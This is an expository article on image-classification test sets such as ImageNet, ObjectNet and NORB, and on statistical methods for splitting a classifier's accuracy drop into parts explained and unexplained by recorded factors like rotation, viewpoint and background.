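# Image test sets built around named factors, and the accuracy loss those factors leave unexplained

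## Test sets, factors and what it means to explain an accuracy drop

An image classifier is a computer program that assigns a photograph a class, such as "teapot" or "bicycle", from a fixed list. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which have many numerical parameters that developers adjust using a training set of labelled photographs. A test set is a collection of labelled photographs kept out of training. Researchers measure how often the classifier's answers match the test set's labels to estimate the share of future photographs it would get right, which nobody can observe directly.

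That substitution is reasonable when the future photographs come from the same source as the test set, and doubtful otherwise. Two test sets from 2019 show how much accuracy can drop. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues had people photograph household objects at home, with the object's rotation, the camera viewpoint and the room assigned at random. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built ImageNetV2 by repeating the process behind the ImageNet test set as closely as they could, without deliberately varying anything. Classifiers that did well on ImageNet lost roughly 40 to 45 percentage points on ObjectNet and 11 to 14 on ImageNetV2. Researchers disagree about how much of either loss the named or matched conditions explain, and some of the disagreement is about what "explain" means.

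### ImageNet and its accuracy scores

The full ImageNet collection holds over 14 million photographs, but researchers usually use the name to mean the part used for an annual competition from 2010 onwards. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes this part, which has 1,000 classes (120 of them breeds of dog), about 1.2 million training photographs, and a validation set of 50,000, with fifty for each class. The organisers also held 100,000 test images whose labels they did not release. Most papers have instead used the validation set as their test set, as well as for developing their models.

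ImageNet's photographs came from Flickr and other search engines. The organisers searched for synonyms of each class name, in English and in translation, then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check whether each picture contained the object. Several workers voted on each picture, and the organisers kept it only if a convincing majority said yes. When Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images by hand, they found five wrong labels. The labels are accurate, but they name only the object. Nobody chose how a chair should be oriented or where the camera should be placed, so the mix of backgrounds and viewpoints is whatever people tend to put online.

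Top-1 accuracy is the percentage of test images for which the classifier's highest-ranked answer matches the label. Top-5 accuracy counts an image as correct if the label appears among the five highest-ranked answers. The competition used the top-5 measure because each image has one label but may show several objects. If a picture of an apple beside a strawberry is labelled "strawberry", answering "apple" is only a minor mistake. The two scores can differ widely. The best ImageNet model that Recht and colleagues tested had a top-1 accuracy of 83% and a top-5 accuracy of 96% on the original images. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports that the competition winner's top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, which left little room for improvement, and puts a trained human's error at about 5%.

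The accuracy drop is accuracy on the original test set minus accuracy on the new one, over the same classes, in percentage points. Chance in the choice of images can produce a small drop by itself. With 10,000 test images, the 95% confidence interval around an accuracy extends at most about one point either way.

Researchers had measured drops of this kind before ObjectNet. *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011) trained car and person classifiers on each of six image collections and tested every classifier on all six. It scored them by average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks pictures with the object above pictures without it. Car classifiers averaged 53.4% on the collection they were trained on and 27.5% on the others. The person classifier trained on ImageNet was an exception. It scored 20.7% on ImageNet and 33.9% on the others, mainly because two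 of the other collections were much easier for it. So a difference in score between two test sets reflects both how well the classifier transfers and how hard the pictures are.

Torralba and Efros suspected four causes: collectors had selected different kinds of scene, photographers framed objects in habitual ways, annotators disagreed about what to call things, and the collections differed in what their pictures without a car looked like. They did not divide the 26-point loss on cars among the four causes, and it is hard to see how they could have, because the collections differed in so many unrecorded ways. Dividing the loss requires a record of the conditions in each picture, and the terms for such a record come from the design of experiments.

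### A small factorial test

Suppose a researcher wants to know how a classifier copes with mugs. She photographs mugs in a kitchen and in a garden, from the side and from above. Background and viewpoint are her factors, the conditions that the test deliberately varies or records. Kitchen and garden are the levels of the factor "background". A combination of levels of all the factors, such as "garden, from above", is a cell, and she has four of them. A factorial test runs a system over planned combinations like these in order to estimate the effect of each factor. Say she takes 100 photographs in each cell and finds these accuracies:

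| | Kitchen | Garden | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the side | 90% | 80% | 85% |
| From above | 70% | 40% | 55% |
| Average | 80% | 60% | 70% |

The main effect of background is the change in accuracy from kitchen to garden, averaged over the viewpoints, which is 20 points. The main effect of viewpoint is 30 points. The garden lowers accuracy by 10 points from the side and by 30 from above. When one factor's effect depends on the level of another, this is called an interaction. The word also covers dependence on the object class, as when a garden background hurts the recognition of mugs but doesn't affect that of watering cans. Interactions make it harder to predict accuracy in an untested cell. If the researcher had skipped "garden, from above" and assumed that effects add up, she would have predicted 60% there (90, less 10, less 20), but the true figure is 40%.

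Replication means taking several photographs in each cell, preferably of different mugs. With only one photograph, nobody can tell whether the cell is hard or the mug is odd. Even with 100 photographs, a measured accuracy of 40% has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so accuracy estimates from small cells are rough. Randomisation means assigning mugs to cells at random. If the researcher had used her good mugs in the kitchen and taken the chipped ones outside, the 20 points would include an unknown contribution from the chips.

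### Splitting a drop into two parts

Now take two test sets with the same object classes, an old one and a new one, and suppose that somebody has recorded a condition z, such as the type of background, for every image in both. Write P₁(z) for the share of the old set's images at level z and a₁(z) for the classifier's accuracy on them, and P₂(z) and a₂(z) for the same quantities in the new set. Overall accuracy is the average of the level accuracies weighted by the shares, and a line of algebra then gives

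drop = Σ [P₁(z) − P₂(z)] a₁(z) + Σ P₂(z) [a₁(z) − a₂(z)]

with both sums running over the levels z. The first sum, the mix term, is the part of the drop due to the changed mix of conditions. It is what "explained by z" will mean. The other sum is the residual drop, the part that remains after adjusting for z, and it comes from lower accuracy at the same level of z.

An invented case with convenient numbers shows how it works:

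| Background | Share of old set | Accuracy, old | Share of new set | Accuracy, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 90% | 80% | 50% | 60% |
| Unusual | 10% | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| All images | 100% | 78% | 100% | 45% |

The drop is 33 points. To split it, imagine a third test set with the new mix of backgrounds and the old accuracy on each type of background. The classifier would score 70% on it, half of 80 plus half of 60. The mix term is the 8-point drop from 78% to 70%, and the residual drop is the 25 points from 70% to the actual 45%. The new set's larger share of unusual backgrounds accounts for roughly a quarter of the loss. The rest comes from the classifier doing worse on both typical and unusual backgrounds.

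Mortality researchers have long used the same method. Keiding and Clayton describe indirect standardisation, which applies the death rates of a standard population, age group by age group, to the age distribution of the population under study. The result is the number of deaths that would have occurred at the standard rates. The imaginary score of 70% is calculated in the same way, with backgrounds in place of ages. In machine learning, *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same two-part formula, written in terms of average loss (a measure of error) instead of accuracy. All these formulas hold the classifier fixed. If a developer replaces the classifier at the same time as the data change, the formula needs another term. *TRACE* (2026) gives an upper bound on the total change that separates the effect of the new data from the effect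 of the new model.

### The order of adjustment

The imaginary third test set could just as well have had the old mix of backgrounds and the new accuracies. The classifier would then score 57% (0.9 × 60 plus 0.1 × 30). The residual drop would be 21 points (from 78% to 57%), and the mix term would be 12 points (from 57% to 45%). The data and the 33-point total are the same, but the explained part is 50% larger.

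The four points whose attribution depends on the order of the calculation come from an interaction between background and test set. An unusual background lowers accuracy by 20 points in the old set and 30 in the new one. The share of images with unusual backgrounds is 40 percentage points higher in the new set, and 40% of the extra 10 points is 4. These 4 points arise only because both the mix of backgrounds and the accuracies changed, and nothing about the images determines which change they should be attributed to. If an unusual background had lowered accuracy equally in both sets, the order would not have mattered.

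One solution is to average over the orders in which the changes could have happened. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) does this by treating each possible change as a player in a cooperative game and computing its Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. Each change's share is the average effect on performance of introducing it, taken across all orders. The background example has two changes and therefore two orders, and averaging them gives 10 points for the mix and 23 for the residual. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of changes, so Zhang and colleagues use approximations for long lists. Averaging is a fair convention, but it doesn't uncover a true split, and a paper that reports a single figure for the "explained" share relies on a convention even if it doesn't state one.

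Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) present the most general method of this family in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*. They compare accuracies on a shared distribution, a mix of conditions between the old and the new that gives most weight to conditions common in both sets. Their preferred formula makes each condition's weight proportional to P₁P₂/(P₁ + P₂). In the background example, this gives a mix of about 79% typical and 21% unusual, and the drop splits into three pieces. Moving from the old mix to the shared one, at the old accuracies, lowers overall accuracy by 2.1 points. Replacing the old accuracies with the new ones on the shared mix lowers it by 22.1. Moving from the shared mix to the new one, at the new accuracies, lowers it by 8.8. The two mix pieces total 10.9 points, between the 8 and the 12 found above.

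Cai and colleagues designed the method for conditions too numerous to tabulate. Instead of counting levels, they train a second classifier to predict which of the two sets an example came from, and they give the most weight to examples whose set it can barely predict. The condition z can then be almost anything, including a few recorded labels, a long list of measurements, or the internal features a neural network computes from an image.

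### Conditions recorded in one set only

Every version of the split requires knowing the mix of conditions in both test sets. This is a practical obstacle with photographs from the web, because a new test set may come with a careful record of its factors while the old one has only class names. We then know P₂ and a₂ but not P₁ and a₁.

Even if the old mix is unknown, the new accuracies limit how much of the drop the changed mix can explain. With the new accuracies as weights, the mix term is the score that the old mix would get at the new accuracies, minus the actual new score. That hypothetical score cannot exceed the new set's accuracy at its easiest level, which is 60% in the example. So the changed mix explains at most 60 − 45 = 15 of the 33 points, and at least 18 are residual. This limit holds only for this order of adjustment, and it assumes that every background in the old set also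 appears in the new one. The limit is looser when there are many small cells, because the highest of many noisy cell accuracies will be high partly by luck.

A record of both sets does not help where the sets do not overlap. If the old set contains no upside-down chairs, then a₁ for upside-down chairs does not exist, and we cannot tell whether the classifier got worse at them. Cai and colleagues compare the two sets only on the conditions they share and assign the poor results on rare or unseen conditions to the last of their three pieces. In one test, they trained a model to predict from census data whether a person has a job, using only people aged 25 or under, and evaluated it on the general population. The last piece came to 17.2 points, and the other two were close to zero. They note that the decomposition is not valid if the two sets have no conditions in common.

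Even with perfect records, the mix term may not measure the causal effect of changing the background. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a model predicts y by multiplying x by a constant. Either y arises first and x is a noisy copy of it, or the reverse. If the mean of whichever variable arises first shifts by a given amount, the model's average error changes equally in both cases, although the cause is y in one and x in the other. They conclude that attribution requires knowing how the data were generated. With photographs, if people who upload pictures with odd backgrounds also tend to own odd objects, the old set's accuracy on unusual backgrounds already includes the effect of the objects. Random assignment removes that problem from the new set but not from the old one.

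### Residual drop and within-cell variation

A residual drop can come from an ordinary, measurable variable that nobody recorded, as a second experiment on census data by Cai and colleagues shows. They trained an employment model on people in West Virginia, where its accuracy was 70%, and applied it to Maryland, where its accuracy was 61%. They had deliberately left out education, which affects employment and is higher in Maryland. The decomposition attributed 6.3 points of the drop to the residual and only about 2 to the changed mix of recorded characteristics. When they added education and retrained the model, still on West Virginia alone, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

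The choice of z can reverse the split. Cai and colleagues also examined two neural networks that classify land use from satellite images, trained on pictures from before 2013 and tested on pictures from 2016 and later. For z they used the features that each network computed just before its final answer. Both networks lost about 7 points of accuracy. The changed mix of features accounted for the whole loss in the network with standard training. In the other network, which was trained to favor features that look alike in the old and new pictures, 5.3 of the 7 points were residual. A claim that part of a drop is "unexplained" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies z.

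The residual drop is a difference between averages. It is separate from within-cell variation, where some photographs are easier to recognise than others that share the same level of every factor. A trained classifier always gives the same answer to the same file, so one can measure how easy an image is by its chance of correct recognition across many classifiers, defined as the share of classifiers, trained in the same way from different random starting points, that get it right.

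Accuracy is 30% on the images with unusual backgrounds in the new set. Every image could have a 30% chance of being recognised, or three in ten could always be recognised and the other seven never. The cell average and the residual drop are the same either way, but in the second case the average describes none of the images. The variance of a right-or-wrong outcome with average p is p(1 − p), here 0.21. It is the sum of the variance in chances *between* images and the average variance *within* each image. The between-image part is zero if every image has the same chance, and the whole 0.21 if each image is always or never recognised.

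The residual drop and the within-cell variation can each be large without the other. A poor camera that lowered every image's chance of being classified correctly by the same 25 percentage points would create a residual drop but no within-cell variation. Two test sets drawn at random from the same pool of photographs would have no residual drop beyond sampling error, even if the photographs within a cell differed greatly.

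A change in the mix of images can show up in the residual if it involves a condition that nobody recorded. Suppose that among unusual backgrounds the classifier recognises 70% of brightly lit objects and 20% of dim ones, in both the old set and the new. If 80% of the old images in this cell are bright, accuracy there is 60%. If only 20% of the new ones are, it is 30%. These are the figures in the table above, and a researcher who had recorded lighting would have attributed the cell's entire 30-point loss to the change in mix instead of the residual. However, a hidden change in mix can lower a cell's accuracy by at most the gap between its easiest and hardest kinds of image, so if all the images in a cell are about equally hard, a large residual must have some other source.

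## Five ways to control what varies in a set of photographs

Researchers who call their photographs "controlled" for viewpoint may have used any of five methods. They may have photographed every object from every viewpoint, or asked people to use viewpoints that a computer picked at random. They may have built the scenes in software and placed a virtual camera in each. They may have labeled the viewpoint in existing photographs, or picked new photographs so that each viewpoint is as common as in an older set. These methods differ in how much of the picture they leave unrecorded and which conditions they leave free to vary, so they support different conclusions about a classifier's accuracy.

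### Crossing every level on a turntable

The strictest method is to cross the factors, photographing every object at every combination of factor levels. LeCun, Huang and Bottou (2004), in *Learning Methods for Generic Object Recognition with Invariance to Pose and Lighting*, did this with 50 toys: ten each of animals, human figures, airplanes, trucks and cars. They put each toy on a turntable among four studio lights and photographed it with a pair of cameras on a swivelling arm. A computer stepped through 36 turntable angles, 9 camera elevations and 6 combinations of lights, or 1,944 settings per toy. The collection, called NORB, has 194,400 pictures.

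LeCun and colleagues wanted shape to be the only clue a classifier could use. They painted every toy the same green and converted the pictures to greyscale. They also rescaled the toys to a common size, because most of the airplanes were bigger than the human figures. Finally, they cut out each toy with its shadow and pasted it onto other backgrounds, some of them cluttered scenes with a second toy near the edge.

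Crossing the factors puts the same objects in every combination of conditions, so if a classifier does worse under one lamp than under four, the choice of toys is not the reason. With the same 25 test toys each time, the best network's error was 7.1% on plain backgrounds, 10.6% on textured ones and 16.7% on cluttered ones. The rise isn't purely an effect of background, because LeCun and colleagues trained a separate network for each kind and added a "no object" class to the two harder tests. NYU's *NORB* project page lists a later network with an error of 7.8% on the cluttered pictures, so the size of the effect also depends on the classifier.

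Experimenters still have to choose which objects to photograph. NORB's basic test set has 24,300 pairs of pictures of only five toys from each category. This is enough to measure how lighting affects those toys, but it reveals very little about animals or trucks in general. Experimenters also choose the range over which each factor varies. In NORB, the cameras stayed between 30 and 70 degrees above the horizontal, and no toy was upside down.

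The same recorded level can also mean different things for different objects. LeCun and colleagues started each toy in a different pose, so "0 degrees" may mean facing left for one animal and partly to the right for another. The main effect of turntable angle therefore doesn't show whether classifiers are less accurate on front views than on side views. To measure that, someone would first have to work out which way each toy faced.

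For *iLab-20M*, Borji, Izadi and Itti (2016) photographed about 700 toy vehicles from 15 categories on a turntable. They used 8 rotations, 11 cameras on a semicircular arch above the turntable, 5 lighting conditions and 3 focus levels, which gives 1,320 images per vehicle per background. They photographed every vehicle against at least 14 backgrounds, for a total of almost 22 million images.

Two factors in iLab-20M, background and lighting, are each mixed with another variable. Most backgrounds were printed satellite pictures that suited the vehicle, with boats on water and trains on tracks, so comparing water with road also means comparing boats with cars. Only the plain coloured sheets appeared behind every toy. Borji and colleagues also changed the cameras' exposure setting when they switched from four lamps to one, so "lighting" in their data combines the light's direction with the exposure.

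They used AlexNet, a 2012 network trained on ImageNet. In most experiments they left the network unchanged and trained a simple classifier on its internal features. Using features from one of the later layers, the classifier identified the lighting condition every time and the rotation or camera position 60% to 80% of the time. So a network trained only to name objects still carries information about the conditions of the photograph, at least up to that layer.

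Another experiment compared two ways of choosing a fixed number of training images. One took all the settings of an object before moving on to the next, and the other drew images at random across objects and settings. Random drawing gave better accuracy in predicting the category and, to the surprise of Borji and colleagues, the settings too. They attributed this to the greater number of different objects. This result is about training, but it suggests that the differences between one boat and another matter a good deal even when a collection varies the camera and lighting thoroughly.

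Borji and colleagues also tested how well classifiers transfer between turntable pictures and ordinary photographs. With four categories (boat, tank, bus and train), a classifier trained on 2,000 ImageNet photographs was right on 96.5% of other ImageNet photographs, while one trained on 2,000 turntable pictures was right on 66.9%. Training on ImageNet and testing on turntable pictures gave an accuracy of 55.6%. They attribute the losses to differences in texture and image statistics, which were not among their factors. *RGBD Datasets* (2016), a survey of collections that record depth as well as colour, adds other possible causes: turntable pictures tend to lack occlusion (one object partly hiding another), changes of light and varying distance. iLab-20M varies the light but keeps the toys unobstructed and at a nearly constant distance.

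Crossing lets an experimenter remove cells at will, which can't easily be done with ordinary photographs. Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020), in *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, took six iLab-20M categories and six viewing angles, a grid of 36 cells. They withheld six cells, one from each row and column, and trained networks to name both the category and the angle using some of the other 30. They kept the number of training images fixed. As they spread those images over more cells, accuracy on the withheld cells rose substantially, while accuracy on the cells seen in training fell somewhat. An experimenter can measure this effect only if images are available for every cell.

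### Rendering, labelling and matching

With rendered images, a designer sets every condition as a number and can change one while holding the rest exactly fixed. Madan and colleagues built Biased-Cars, a set of 15,000 rendered street scenes with five car models. They chose how often each model appeared at each angle, and they controlled the paint colour, clutter, occlusion and light. Results from rendered images may not carry over to photographs. Barbu and colleagues considered simulated images much easier for classifiers than real ones, and they photographed real objects for ObjectNet.

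One way to investigate the difference is to pair photographs with renderings. *Beyond Photo Realism for Domain Adaptation from Synthetic Data* (2019) does this for 4,050 photographs of NORB's 25 training toys, using scans of the toys to render each image with the toy and camera positioned as in the photograph. The two images in a pair match on every factor on NORB's list. If a classifier recognised the toy in the rendering but not in the photograph, the cause would have to be something not on the list, such as the way the paint reflects light.

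Labelling afterwards means having annotators record the pose, lighting, background and other factors in existing photographs, as ImageNet-X later did for ImageNet. The labels can show what mix of conditions an old test set contains, but they can't change that mix. If nearly all the upside-down chairs are in dim storerooms, nobody can separate the effect of being upside down from the effect of the storeroom. Some combinations of factors will have no photographs at all. Madan and colleagues could carry out only some of their experiments on UIUC3D because its categories and viewpoints combine so unevenly. The labels also depend on what annotators notice and on where they draw the line between, say, "dim" and "normal".

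In matching, the collectors measure some property of the old images and choose new ones so that the property has the same distribution. Recht and colleagues did this for ImageNetV2 with selection frequency, the share of annotators who say that an image belongs to its class. In the formula, P₁ then equals P₂ for the matched property, so the mix term is zero and the whole drop is residual by construction. If the measurement is noisy, though, two sets can match on the measured values and differ on the true ones. Properties unrelated to the matched one can also still vary, so two sets with matched selection frequencies could differ in viewpoint or camera quality.

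### Random instructions in ObjectNet

ObjectNet uses the remaining method, random assignment by instruction. Its makers had workers on Mechanical Turk pose and photograph the objects.

Barbu and colleagues began by listing 420 common household objects. They dropped 55 that were hard to move (beds), unsafe (fire alarms), confusing (people disagreed about what an armband is), private or alive. Another 52, such as golf clubs, were too rare, which left 313 classes.

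A worker saw ten object names, picked one that was in the house or asked for ten more, and then continued on a phone. The software offered common objects less often to keep the classes balanced. It described the object in one to four words and showed no picture, because a picture might have led workers to choose objects that looked alike. The exceptions were forks and spoons, which had rough sketches because people disagreed about which side was which. The phone then showed a box with two labelled faces, such as the front and top of a chair. One animation turned the box from an ordinary position to the required one, and another showed where to hold the camera. The worker carried the object to the assigned room, posed it, lined it up with an outline of the box on the camera screen and took the picture.

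ObjectNet used 4 rooms (kitchen, living room, bedroom and washroom), 3 viewpoints (from the top, at 45 degrees and from the side) and 50 rotations, which makes 600 combinations for a class whose objects can take every rotation. An average class has about 160 photographs, so at least about 440 of its 600 combinations have none. Pooled over all 313 classes, there are about 83 photographs per combination. That is enough to estimate main effects, but each class has too few photographs to show how particular combinations affect it. Although ObjectNet is known for its controls, Madan and colleagues list it among the collections that are either small or lack control over how categories and viewpoints combine.

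In total 5,982 workers sent in 95,824 photographs, and Barbu and colleagues kept 50,000. The main reasons for rejection overlapped:

- In 23% of the photographs, the worker had no such object and had photographed a picture of one on a screen.
- Another 20% came from centralised locations that employ Mechanical Turk workers, where the same background would have recurred across many people.
- About 10% showed the wrong room, a face or other private information.

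The people who checked the photographs had instructions to reject only clear violations, so that the test set would not favour images that are easy for humans. ImageNet's organisers, by contrast, required a convincing majority of votes to accept an image. The two test sets therefore differ in how strictly people screened the images, as well as in rotation, viewpoint and background.

Random assignment balances differences that nobody measured, such as phone quality. A worker with a good phone is as likely to be assigned "kitchen" as "bedroom", so with enough photographs these differences even out across the levels of each factor, though they still add to the variation within each cell. The 50,000 photographs are also not fully independent, because each worker submitted 16 on average, presumably with the same phone in the same few rooms.

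The balance applies to the instructions, which workers may not have followed exactly. Barbu and colleagues found that workers could pose an object to within about 20 degrees, depending on the axis. Fifty directions spread evenly over a sphere are roughly 30 degrees apart, so a 20-degree error can leave an object closer to a neighbouring rotation than to the requested one. ObjectNet's labels record the requested rotation, so such errors tend to mix the levels together and make the effect of rotation look smaller than it is. Rejecting bad photographs can also unbalance the set if some poses produce them more often, and some classes lack certain rotations altogether.

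Several conditions had no instruction at all:

- Which object of its class the worker used.
- The lighting.
- The camera.
- The distance from camera to object (although the outline on the screen presumably kept objects at a similar size in the picture).
- Clutter.
- The place in the room.
- Whether the worker held the object or propped it up.

Barbu and colleagues name several of the consequences. Some classes appear in a hand more often than others, some tend to have a particular colour, and some are harder to rotate, so pose is still correlated with class. The photographs may not cover all the shapes and textures a class can have. The collection is limited to moderately sized indoor objects that people can pick up safely.

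Reviewers for NeurIPS (2019), the conference where the paper appeared, raised similar points. One objected that the controls left out occlusion and clutter, and that the required rotations introduced a bias because some objects lay in unnatural positions or in somebody's hand. Barbu and colleagues agreed in their published reply that ObjectNet "has its own biases". A second reviewer suggested using the phones' augmented-reality software, which tracks position, to pose objects more accurately than people can by eye.

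Claims about a condition are hard to check when a dataset doesn't record it. ObjectNet, for example, has no label for clutter. An MIT CSAIL press release, *Object-recognition dataset stumps the world’s best vision models*, describes the objects as displayed in "clutter-strewn rooms", but according to the paper, many of the backgrounds are not particularly cluttered. Checking either description would mean going back to the photographs.

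### A chair in the washroom

Asking a worker to photograph a chair in the washroom can change more than what most people would call the background, the wall behind the chair. A washroom is often small, so the worker may have to stand closer or leave a leg out of the picture. It may have no window, and the only light may come from a lamp above a mirror. Towels and bottles may also appear in the picture. Even the chair may change, because someone who owns both an armchair and a folding chair will probably carry the folding one.

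Randomisation doesn't balance the light or the distance, because both depend on which room the computer picks. It can balance phone quality, which is fixed before the room is picked.

In the earlier lighting example, accuracy was 70% on bright objects and 20% on dim ones. If 80% of the kitchen photographs are bright but only 20% of the washroom photographs are, accuracy is 60% in kitchens and 30% in washrooms. An analyst would correctly estimate a 30-point effect of background from randomised data, even though the background made no difference to the classifier.

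The factor "background" in ObjectNet measures the effect of telling a worker to use one room instead of another, including everything else that changes with the room in ordinary homes, such as the lighting. That is a real causal effect, and it may be the one a user cares about. A company whose app has to recognise objects in washrooms wants to know its accuracy there, including the effect of dim lamps. A developer deciding what to fix needs to separate the effect of the room's appearance from that of its lighting, because extra training pictures with tiled walls won't help a classifier that fails in poor light. Separating them would require pasting the same chair onto different rooms, as LeCun and colleagues did with their toys, or putting the same lamp in every room. Recording each photograph's brightness and adjusting for it would also help, but less reliably, because brightness wasn't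 assigned at random and may be correlated with distance or clutter.

"Background" can also refer to how well the object suits the room. Axios' *An obstacle course to make AI better* (2019) presented ObjectNet this way, giving a kettle in a bathroom and floss in a kitchen as examples of rare situations that people still understand at once. If odd pairings are what confuse classifiers, accuracy in bathrooms should be lower for kettles and higher for floss. The main effect of room averages over all classes, so these gains and losses partly cancel. The effect of odd pairings would appear in the interaction between room and class, but ObjectNet has only about 40 photographs of each class in each room. At an accuracy of around 30%, the difference between two rooms for a single class has a margin of error of about 20 points either way. A study could still group the classes by their usual room and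 compare the groups, but it would need a list of usual rooms, which the basic labels don't contain.

The other two factors, rotation and viewpoint, are also hard to vary on their own. A mug stands upright by itself but needs a hand or a prop to stay at an angle, so rotating an object often adds something new to the picture. Viewpoint affects the background, since a chair photographed from above has the floor behind it in any room.

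Barbu and colleagues reported that accuracy on ObjectNet mostly recovered from its large drop when they kept only the easiest rooms, viewpoints and rotations. This doesn't rule out another variable, such as lighting, as the main cause of the drop, although the second NeurIPS reviewer thought it did. If washrooms are dim, removing them also removes many of the dim photographs.

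## How much of the ObjectNet drop rotation, viewpoint and background explain

Barbu and colleagues attributed ObjectNet's accuracy drop to its random rotations, viewpoints and rooms. As evidence, they broke down one network's accuracy by factor and tried retraining the network on ObjectNet's own photographs. The breakdown gives a rough upper limit on how much the three factors can explain, which is probably well below the whole drop. The retraining test provides little evidence about the cause. Experiments with rendered images show that rotation and background can each greatly reduce a classifier's accuracy, but not how much they reduce it on ObjectNet.

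### The results of 2019

Barbu and colleagues tested six networks trained on ImageNet: AlexNet (2012), VGG-19 (2014), ResNet-152 (2016), Inception-v4 (2017), and NASNet-A and PNASNet-5L (both 2018). They compared accuracy on the 113 classes that occur in both ImageNet and ObjectNet. Every network's top-1 and top-5 accuracy was 40 to 45 points lower on ObjectNet. Mayo, one of ObjectNet's makers, reports a similar drop, from 71% to 25%, in the master's thesis *Understanding object recognition performance at scale in machines and humans* (2019).

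In 2019, networks that did better on ImageNet also did better on ObjectNet, but the gap between the two scores showed no sign of narrowing. Later classifiers have scored much higher on ObjectNet. In a preliminary 2019 test, seven annotators named the objects with about 95% accuracy, so most of the pictures contain enough information to identify the object. The pictures that people consistently got wrong showed either an unusual example of the class or a view that hid too much of the object. ObjectNet's factors include viewpoint but not how unusual the example is.

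Barbu and colleagues did this breakdown with ResNet-152, which had a top-1 accuracy of 29% on the overlap classes. For each class, they calculated the network's accuracy in each room and ranked the rooms from best to worst. They then averaged the classes' accuracies at each rank, combining the best room for chairs with the best room for teapots. They did the same for rotation and viewpoint. The gap between the best and worst ranks was about 20 points for rotation and about 15 each for background and viewpoint. They also wrote that accuracy was "mostly restored" to ImageNet's level when only the better conditions were kept, but they gave no figure.

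Ranking rooms within each class is useful because a plain average would hide a room's opposite effects on different objects. But the resulting gap combines the room's main effect with the interaction between room and class. It also includes chance, because the "best" room for a class may be the one where the network scored highest by chance.

Object class affected accuracy more than rotation, viewpoint or background did. ResNet-152 recognised plungers, safety pins and drills 60% to 80% of the time, but French presses, pitchers and plates less than 5% of the time.

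### From the best conditions to a ceiling

The calculations below test the claim that the better conditions restore most of the accuracy. They use figures from Barbu and colleagues, who did not publish these calculations themselves.

ImageNet's labels don't record rotation, viewpoint or background, so nobody can calculate from them how much of the ObjectNet drop the changed mix of these conditions explains. At most, it explains the difference between accuracy in ObjectNet's easiest conditions and accuracy on ObjectNet overall. Any gap between accuracy in those easiest conditions and accuracy on ImageNet is residual. ImageNet presumably has some awkward photographs too, so the changed mix would explain less than this maximum.

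If average accuracy is halfway between accuracy at the best and worst levels of each factor, moving from average to best gains half the gap between those levels: 7.5 points for background, 10 for rotation and 7.5 for viewpoint. If these gains can be added together, accuracy on ObjectNet rises by 25 points, from 29% to 54%. The network's accuracy was 40 to 45 points higher on ImageNet than on ObjectNet, so the three factors leave 15 to 20 points unexplained, more than a third of the drop.

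The result depends on both assumptions:

| Assumption about ResNet-152 | Accuracy in the best conditions | Points of the drop left over |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric gaps, gains add | 54% | 15 to 20 |
| Symmetric gaps, gains multiply | 62% | 7 to 12 |
| One level stands out as best, gains add | 70% | 0 to 4 |
| One level stands out as worst, gains add | 38% | 31 to 36 |

In the second row, each factor multiplies accuracy by a ratio. For example, accuracy rises from 29% to 36.5% in the best room, a ratio of 1.26. In the third row, one room is 15 points better than three equally bad ones, so the best room is 11 points above the average instead of 7.5. In the fourth row, one room is 15 points worse than three equally good ones. The last two rows are also based on the assumption that the network's accuracy follows the same lopsided pattern across all fifty rotations.

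The three gaps don't establish that accuracy is "mostly restored", though it could be. That would be true only if the gains multiply or if a single level of each factor stands out from the rest. The symmetric rows seem more plausible, partly because ranking tends to produce symmetric gaps when much of the variation is due to chance.

### Too few photographs for the combinations

To check directly whether the gains add or multiply, we would need to measure accuracy in the best combination of room, rotation and viewpoint. According to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022), ObjectNet has 18,574 photographs of the overlap classes, or about 164 per class. That is far too few to cover the 600 combinations possible for an object that can take every rotation.

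With so few photographs, choosing the best combination for each class is meaningless. ResNet-152 would correctly classify about 48 of the 164 photographs in a typical class. If the photographs were spread at random over 600 cells, about 37 of those 48 would be alone in their cells, giving those cells an accuracy of 100%. An analyst who kept the best cell for each class would therefore appear to restore accuracy to almost 100%, even if rotation, room and viewpoint had no effect. Nothing suggests that Barbu and colleagues did this, but any selection of conditions by their measured accuracy has the same bias to some degree. The size of the bias depends on how many photographs each average includes.

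Pooling the classes would give enough photographs to see whether the effects of room and viewpoint are additive. Averaging over rotations leaves twelve combinations of room and viewpoint, each with about 1,550 photographs of the overlap classes, enough to estimate accuracy in each combination to within about two points. The pooled estimates would not show which combination gives the highest accuracy on teapots, which have only about 14 photographs in each.

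### How ranking creates gaps

Imagine that all four rooms are equally hard. Each class has about 41 photographs per room. At 29% accuracy, an average over 41 photographs has a standard error of

√(0.29 × 0.71 / 41) ≈ 0.071,

or 7.1 points, which is its typical distance from the true value. The four measured accuracies will therefore differ by luck. For four independent draws from a bell curve, the expected distance between the highest and the lowest is 2.06 standard errors, here 14.6 points.

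Averaging over 113 classes makes the estimate of this spurious gap more precise but does not remove the gap. Chance errors normally cancel in an average because some are positive and some negative, but the difference between the best room and the worst room is never negative. If, by chance, accuracy is highest in the washroom for chairs and in the bedroom for mugs, both results enter the "best room" average.

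Assuming 29% accuracy for every class slightly overstates the gap expected by chance, because accuracy varies less by luck in classes the network nearly always gets wrong. With a realistic spread of class accuracies, the expected gap falls to about 13 points. Four equally hard rooms would therefore show a gap of about 13 to 15 points by chance, and Barbu and colleagues reported 15. Three equally hard viewpoints, with about 55 photographs of each class per viewpoint, would show a gap of about 9 to 10 points by chance, and the reported gap was also 15.

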